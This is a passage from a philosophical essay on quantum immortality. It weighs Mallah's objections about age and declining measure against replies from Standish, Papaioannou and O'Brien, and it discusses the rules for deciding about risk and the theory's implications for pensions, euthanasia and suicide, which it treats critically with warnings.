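Standish also tried to turn the age argument against ASSA. He wrote in *Theory of Nothing* that if measure declines with age, ASSA predicts that we should find ourselves among the youngest observer moments, which makes it mysterious that anyone is an adult. In 2009 he said that Mallah's argument predicts "that we should be neonatal infants".

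His claim doesn't fit the numbers. In the model where measure stays flat until age 80 and then halves every year, the chance of being under 18 is 18 ÷ 81.44, or about 22%. Even if measure declines from the first day, making that the most likely single day, many more days come after childhood than during it. Mallah made the same point when he told his critics to look at a cross-section of the population, which has some children, more adults and almost nobody who is extremely old.

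Standish's argument would need a far steeper decline in measure. If measure halved every 18 years from birth, the chance of being a child would be 50%. A 95% chance would require measure to halve about every four years, which would leave fewer than 1 in 100 newborns alive at 30. Mallah estimated that roughly 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30.

Mallah suspected that a different mistake lay behind the argument: looking at the measure of one particular adult instead of the total measure of all the adults a child becomes. A child of four can grow into many different adults. If the child divides equally into N adults, each has only 1/N of the child's measure, but together they have all of it. Mitra had explained this on the list in 2003.

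On 10 February 2009, Standish conceded that measure may decline so slowly over the first 80 years that the argument loses force. He noted that many babies still die in some parts of the world, which adds to the measure of infancy, but that infants may not be conscious until the brain reorganizes itself in the second year. He granted that his objection "may be overegged", but still rejected the age argument because it depends on ASSA.

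### Does relative sampling answer the evidence?

Papaioannou and Mallah came closest to the central issue in their exchange about the three computers. Mallah imagined that the observer hasn't looked at the clock and knows only that it is near 5:01, when the third computer takes over from the other two. The measure before 5:01 is twice the measure after it, so he would bet on "before" at a probability of 2/3. Papaioannou replied that the observer *does* look at the clock, sees that it is 5:00, and can be sure of experiencing the next minute even if the earlier minute has 10<sup>100</sup> times the measure.

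Papaioannou is right that an observer who has read the clock has nothing left to guess about the time, but a known fact can still be evidence about something else. A doctor who is certain that a test came back positive still asks how likely that result would be if the patient were ill and if the patient were well. Mallah asks the same kind of question about being 40.

Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the third computer will run for a minute or for a million years. If the observer has been awake since 5:00 and the clock now shows a few seconds past 5:00, the reading seems to be no evidence of the run's length, since the experiment begins that way in either case. But if the observer wakes with no idea how long the experiment has lasted, uncovers the clock and sees the same reading, most people would suspect that the run is short. The relative rule fits the case with continuous memory,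 and the absolute rule fits the case without it. Standish's supporters can say that ordinary life is like the first case, since people keep track of their age as they live and don't have to discover it.

That is a respectable reason for setting the age evidence aside, but RSSA doesn't explain why we find ourselves so early in an endless life, because under RSSA the question itself is a mistake. Mallah and Standish are also counting different things. Every immortal who uses Mallah's reasoning gets the wrong answer at 40, so the reasoning fails in every immortal *life* but at almost no *moments*, because immortals spend nearly all their time at ages where it no longer misleads them.

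Standish's own use of sampling makes it harder for him to call the question a mistake. In the thread that Dai started, he applied the Doomsday argument to the human population and calculated that, if the argument is valid, the present exponential growth must give way to a decline within 100 years. He added that the same method, applied to the Golden Age of ancient Greece, predicts a decline, and that one did occur around 200 BCE. So he treats his place in the sequence of human births as evidence about humanity's future, but not his current age as evidence about his own. This is consistent, because RSSA includes a random draw at birth and none afterwards. But somebody who doubts the rule will want a reason for random sampling to stop at birth, other than to protect the case for immortality.

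Anciaux's complaint about ASSA raises a similar difficulty. He said that if absolute measure made sense, he ought to be living in a galactic empire with billions and billions of people. RSSA has the same problem because its random draw at birth also favors crowded eras.

### The dispute in 2019

The list returned to the unsettled question in September 2019. One member argued that if quantum immortality is true, a person's life after 120 has infinitely more measure than their life before it, so being younger than 120 refutes it. The same member added that nobody had satisfactorily rebutted Mallah. Another asked why measure should grow with age when objectively it only shrinks. The reply was that a person who lives to 1,000 has more years after 100 than before it.

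Papaioannou replied that the arithmetic has to include all the copies. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> copies of a person live to 100, then all but one die and the last lives to 1,000. Together, the copies live 10<sup>102</sup> years before the age of 100 and only 900 years after it. A copy who didn't know their age should be nearly certain that they were under 100. Papaioannou thought the same copy could also be certain of living to 1,000, and wouldn't notice anything strange on the way.

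The critic objected that this treats a person as a single soul that enters one copy at random. In many worlds, the critic argued, every copy is the person, so the person is certain to survive and to spend most of their years in old age. But if every copy is the person, the total must also include the years of the copies who die, and almost all of those are young years. Old age is typical only if the critic follows just the survivor and counts each of the survivor's years equally, which brings back the flat measure.

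Marchal argued that an immortal's age would soon be too large a number to name, and that from then on they would always have the same age. That might keep an immortal from knowing their age, but it wouldn't lead them to think they were 40.

Papaioannou's example shows that a typical moment can fall in youth even though the chain of experience is very long. But it doesn't establish that each copy approaching 100 should expect to be the one that survives, when all but one of the 10<sup>100</sup> copies are about to die.

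## Do the branches without a survivor matter, and should the belief change what people do?

Mallah's second main objection, which he first made on the list in 1998, starts from the thought that something terrible seems about to happen when all but one of a person's copies are about to die, even though one will live. He holds that when a danger kills someone in half the branches, the loss of measure is for practical purposes the same as a 50% chance of death.

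### An amount and a share

Mallah thinks people believe in quantum immortality because they confuse measure with probability. He takes measure to be an amount of consciousness, and an outcome's "effective probability" to be only its share of the total.

Suppose a danger kills someone in half the branches. The person's measure falls from 1 to 0.5, but the effective probability of being alive afterwards is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 100%, because it includes only the branches where the person survives. This doesn't mean the danger was harmless. After a plague kills half a town, all the remaining residents are alive, but the plague still did harm.

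Measure and probability usually match, so the difference between them is easy to miss. They differ only when total measure changes. When nobody is born or dies, the total stays the same, and an outcome observed in half of the measure also has a probability of 50%.

Mallah argues that the lost half matters by imagining an ordinary universe so large that many planets contain exact copies of the same person. All the copies take the same risk, and half die. If they took several minutes to die, the risk would obviously have been a bad idea. Dying at once would leave just as many people dead and the survivors in exactly the same condition. An immortalist could answer that the minutes of dying were the only bad part, and that a sudden death leaves nobody to suffer. So the example is convincing only to someone who already thinks that losing a copy is bad in itself.

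Mallah has a better argument against the idea that survivors inherit the lost measure. Such inheritance would require the consciousness in one branch to increase when somebody dies in another, although nothing physical passes between them. A functionalist can't accept that, because the amount of consciousness in a branch should depend on what the brains there are doing. Mallah adds that if a single branch could hold a whole observer's worth of consciousness, a harmless measurement with two outcomes would turn one observer's worth into two, creating as much human life as having a baby does.

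Mallah was answering the philosopher Paul Tappenden, who had argued in 2004 that personal expectations may stop following squared amplitudes when death is one of the outcomes. But Tappenden's claim, like Standish's rescaling, can be read as a claim about expectations alone. Dividing by the survivors' measure doesn't move any consciousness from one branch to another. Mallah's argument shows that something is lost, but not how much the person facing the danger should mind.

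### One gamble, two scores

Mallah agrees that this depends on what people value. On many worlds, he argues, someone who understands the situation isn't uncertain about what will happen, because every outcome will. To make a decision is to choose between whole sets of branches, and he proposes scoring each set as follows:

total value = sum, over all branches and everyone in them, of measure × quality of life

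The sum also depends on how long life lasts. In Mallah's example, doubling the Earth's population would be a mistake if it cut the planet's habitable time to a quarter, because there would be half as much life in total, even if its quality did not fall.

Now take an abstract gamble that ends a life in half of all branches and makes it 50% better in the rest. Declining scores 1. Weighted by measure, accepting scores

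(0.5 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.75

so the person should decline. Rescaled to the survivors, accepting scores

(0.5 × 1.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1.5

so the person should accept. Call these the measure rule and the survivor rule. Under the measure rule, the surviving life would have to be twice as good to make up for the risk. Under the survivor rule, the size of the risk has no effect on the score. A gamble that ended the life in 99.9% of branches and made it 1% better in the rest would score 1.01, and the person should still accept. Hardly anyone has preferences like that, which is a strong reason to doubt the survivor rule as a guide to choices.

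Nick Bostrom reaches the same conclusion as the measure rule by restating desires in many-worlds terms. Someone who used to want an outcome to be probable should, after accepting many worlds, want the branches that contain it to have a large share of the squared amplitude. Someone who wanted a low chance of death should want the branches where they die to have a small share. All of the person's decisions then stay the same. This is a sensible way to keep one's values when one's view of physics changes, but an immortalist can ask why such a large change should leave those values intact.

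Sean Carroll's objection to quantum immortality suggests that even the measure rule is too permissive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports Carroll's view that losing a dollar in one branch is no better because someone wins a million in another. After the split, the winner and the loser are different people, so the winner's gains don't compensate the loser. If the surviving half of a life became three times as good, the gamble would score 1.5 under the measure rule, but the copies who died would get none of the benefit. Taken strictly, however, Carroll's point would rule out every risk, including crossing a road to meet a friend, so some weighing across branches is unavoidable.

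### What Standish's view commits him to

Standish's rescaling suggests the survivor rule, but quantum immortality doesn't commit him to using that rule to make choices. A person can be certain of experiencing survival and still want to die in as few branches as possible, just as people care what happens to their children after their own deaths.

In his fullest later reply to Mallah, on the everything-list in February 2009, Standish didn't say which rule he would use. On 6 February, he objected to Mallah's account of the Born rule. Physicists conventionally rescale the quantum state after a measurement, and Standish said that quantum mechanics itself doesn't specify the amplitude of the new state. If he were right, there would be no basis for saying that the survivor's branch has only half of the original measure. Mallah replied that the rescaling makes sense only if the wave function collapses,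 or as a practical convenience. Standish had himself called it "a computational convenience". Mallah's argument is stronger, because in many worlds the other branches still exist after the measurement, and each keeps the amplitude that the Schrödinger equation gives it.

Standish made a fairer criticism in his message of 8 February. He wrote that Mallah hadn't adequately explained "amount of consciousness", effective probability or the measure used for sampling, or how the three are related. In his paper, Mallah assumes that the amount of consciousness in a branch is proportional to its squared amplitude, and he leaves the argument for this to his other work. Without the assumption, a branch with half the squared amplitude needn't contain half as much consciousness.

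Another member, Brent Meeker, rejected the assumption. If consciousness is a computation, Meeker argued, the computation either exists or it doesn't, and a smaller amplitude can't diminish it. Mallah asked how Meeker would explain the Born rule. This is a hard question for anyone who denies that amplitude affects the amount of experience, because they need another reason why observers mostly see the outcomes with large amplitudes. Meeker answered that the rule gives probabilities conditional on the present state, which describes how physicists use it but doesn't explain why it works.

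Papaioannou raised a case that is awkward for both sides, in which someone makes extra copies of him today and switches them off when he goes to sleep. Mallah told him that by evening he wouldn't know whether he was the original, so he would probably not be around tomorrow. Papaioannou thought it absurd that the copies could sap his "life strength". He said that if the original wakes up, then he has survived, whichever copy he was the night before.

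Suppose there are nine extra copies. By Mallah's reckoning, each of the ten has a 90% chance of being one that never wakes. Yet the arrangement is good under the measure rule, because it produces ten days of life today instead of one and changes nothing tomorrow. These two results are consistent, since a short life can be worth having, but they show that a fall in measure is not quite the same as a chance of death, even for practical purposes. Whether the fall is bad depends on what it is compared with. In the gamble, it is a real loss because the alternative is a life that would have continued in every branch.

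Günther Greindl, a philosopher of science in Vienna, told Mallah in the same exchange that his real problem seemed to be with the ethical conclusions people might draw, and that he should address those directly. Greindl suggested that people could care about all their successors, or try to increase the amount of conscious life everywhere. Someone who took that advice could believe in quantum immortality and still decline the gamble.

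### Can anything settle the choice between the rules?

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), Mark O'Brien thinks there may be no fact about which rule is right. He separates the question "What should I expect to happen?" from the question "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" For the first, every branch is relevant and the Born rule applies as usual. For the second, he discards branches without a successor instead of giving them a value of zero. He compares this to asking what sort of home one could give a child, where one's income in futures without a child is irrelevant.

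The comparison works for describing the child's life. But someone deciding whether to have a child must also consider the childless futures, and someone deciding whether to take the gamble is in the same position.

O'Brien makes a stronger case when he discusses formal proofs. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that rational agents must weight branches by squared amplitude. According to O'Brien, their proofs start from a given set of outcomes that a person values, and don't establish whether oblivion belongs in that set when only the person's own experience is at stake. A further axiom could require people to count every branch. But many supporters of Everett's theory like it because it assumes so little, and O'Brien thinks they should be reluctant to add a rule of rationality just to refute the immortalists.

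O'Brien then asks which attitude people could live with. In his story, humanity learns that its power stations have been destroying the world in almost every branch for over twenty years, instantly and without warning. People are terrified at first, then get used to it, and most come to believe in quantum immortality. O'Brien takes this as a sign that the immortalist view fits human psychology better. He anticipates the complaint that this is a bias, and suggests treating it as a revealed preference instead. But only survivors reveal this preference, and getting used to a danger isn't evidence that accepting it is right, as with people who live beside a volcano. His argument also covers only idealized cases in which death comes at the moment of branching, and few real dangers kill that way.

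O'Brien sees another problem with denying that survival can be evidence for many worlds. David Papineau denies it because a survivor learns "I survived", not just "someone survived", and many worlds doesn't make that particular person's survival more likely. O'Brien points out that Roger White uses the same reasoning to argue that other universes can't explain why ours is suited to life, though Papineau, Carroll and Wallace all find that explanation viable. O'Brien adds that the reasoning requires a personal essence beyond the physical and psychological facts.

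Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without either drawback. He supposes that 200 people out of 10 billion face a danger that kills half of them. About 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so being a survivor is equally probable on both views. Our universe is different because, if it were the only one, there would probably be no observers at all.

Alexey Turchin has two replies to the objection about declining measure. One is that some preferences don't depend on measure. If all I want is for some version of me to see the year 3000, it makes no difference how few versions do. This is true, but most people want more than that. Turchin's other reply is that histories can merge when minds become simpler. Two people who have each forgotten nearly everything might share an observer moment, which then has the combined measure of both histories. However, merging doesn't add consciousness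 to the total, and it helps only people who have already lost most of what made them distinct.

Turchin also argues that being absent from a branch isn't the same as dying there, just as not being on Mars doesn't make a person dead on Mars. The gamble is different because the person was already living in the branches where they die.

Wei Dai's approach shows that the choice between the rules depends on who benefits. Dai's copied prisoner was guessing about a die roll to help his family, so he counted universes instead of copies. Papaioannou replied that a selfish reward would change the problem. If every copy who guessed correctly received a treat, "yes" would reward 91 copies and "no" only nine.

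Under Dai's method, the choice of rule for the gamble depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants as much good life as possible should use the measure rule. The survivor rule suits only someone who cares how the survivors fare but not how many there are. Being certain of experiencing survival doesn't make a person indifferent to the number of survivors.

### Pensions, euthanasia and kindness

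Standish's practical advice in *Theory of Nothing* nevertheless relies on the survivor rule. He recommends lifetime pensions, which pay out as long as the holder lives. Suppose a 65-year-old can choose between 150,000 now and 10,000 a year for life, and that people of that age live another 15 years on average. Ignoring interest, the two offers are worth the same under the measure rule. Under the survivor rule the pension is a bargain, because the fund bases its price on the usual death rate while the holder expects the payments never to stop.

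But the pension has to last as well. In a branch where someone reaches 300, the fund may have failed, or 10,000 may no longer buy a loaf of bread. A pension also protects people with ordinary lifespans from outliving their savings, so the advice can be good even if the theory is false.

Standish argues against euthanasia on the grounds that, from the patient's point of view, it can't end suffering and may even leave the surviving patient worse off. Turchin agrees that endless survival would make euthanasia impractical, because of the risk of eternal suffering. But if they are right, a natural death can't end the patient's suffering either. A terminally ill patient who refuses euthanasia continues only in the unlikely branches where the illness doesn't kill, and may suffer there too. The argument therefore depends on whether patients who survive euthanasia are worse off than those who survive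 the illness, and immortality alone doesn't determine that. The measure rule leaves the usual arguments for and against euthanasia unchanged.

Standish also presents immortality as a reason for kindness, since someone who will never die can expect to keep living with the results of how they treat other people. One objection is that the multiverse is deterministic, so the share of a person's copies who act well is already fixed, and a resolution to be kind can't change it.

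The objection is too broad, because it would apply equally to looking before crossing the road. A person's deliberation is one of the physical processes that determine the share of branches in which each action happens. Someone who takes other people's interests seriously will act kindly in more of their branches than a similar person who doesn't. Still, the people hurt by the copies who act badly are as real as anyone else, and that is a reason for kindness whether or not anybody lives forever.

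Standish considers three possibilities for what a very long life might be like: medical advances, uploading, and discovering that one has been living in a simulation. His rescaling gives the most weight to whichever is least improbable. Of the three, only medicine already extends lives.

### Deliberate risk

Standish condemns deliberately risking death because of the theory. He also warns that injury is much more likely than the hoped-for result, as his own rescaling implies. Turchin gives a similar warning at the start of his article, where he calls quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against suicide and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

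The harm to other people is the same under either rule. Family and friends are alive in the branches where the person dies, so their grief counts in full even if the person's own death doesn't. O'Brien accepts this and limits the immortalist's reasoning to the value a person gets from their own experience.

Mallah avoided writing publicly about the idea for years because he feared that even criticism would spread it. He also worried that believers might apply it to others and excuse a killing by saying the victim would continue somewhere better. The survivor rule gives no reason to count that death as a loss to the victim. Standish's condemnation of risking one's own life is also easiest to defend if, as Mallah maintains, dying in a branch is a loss to the person who dies there.
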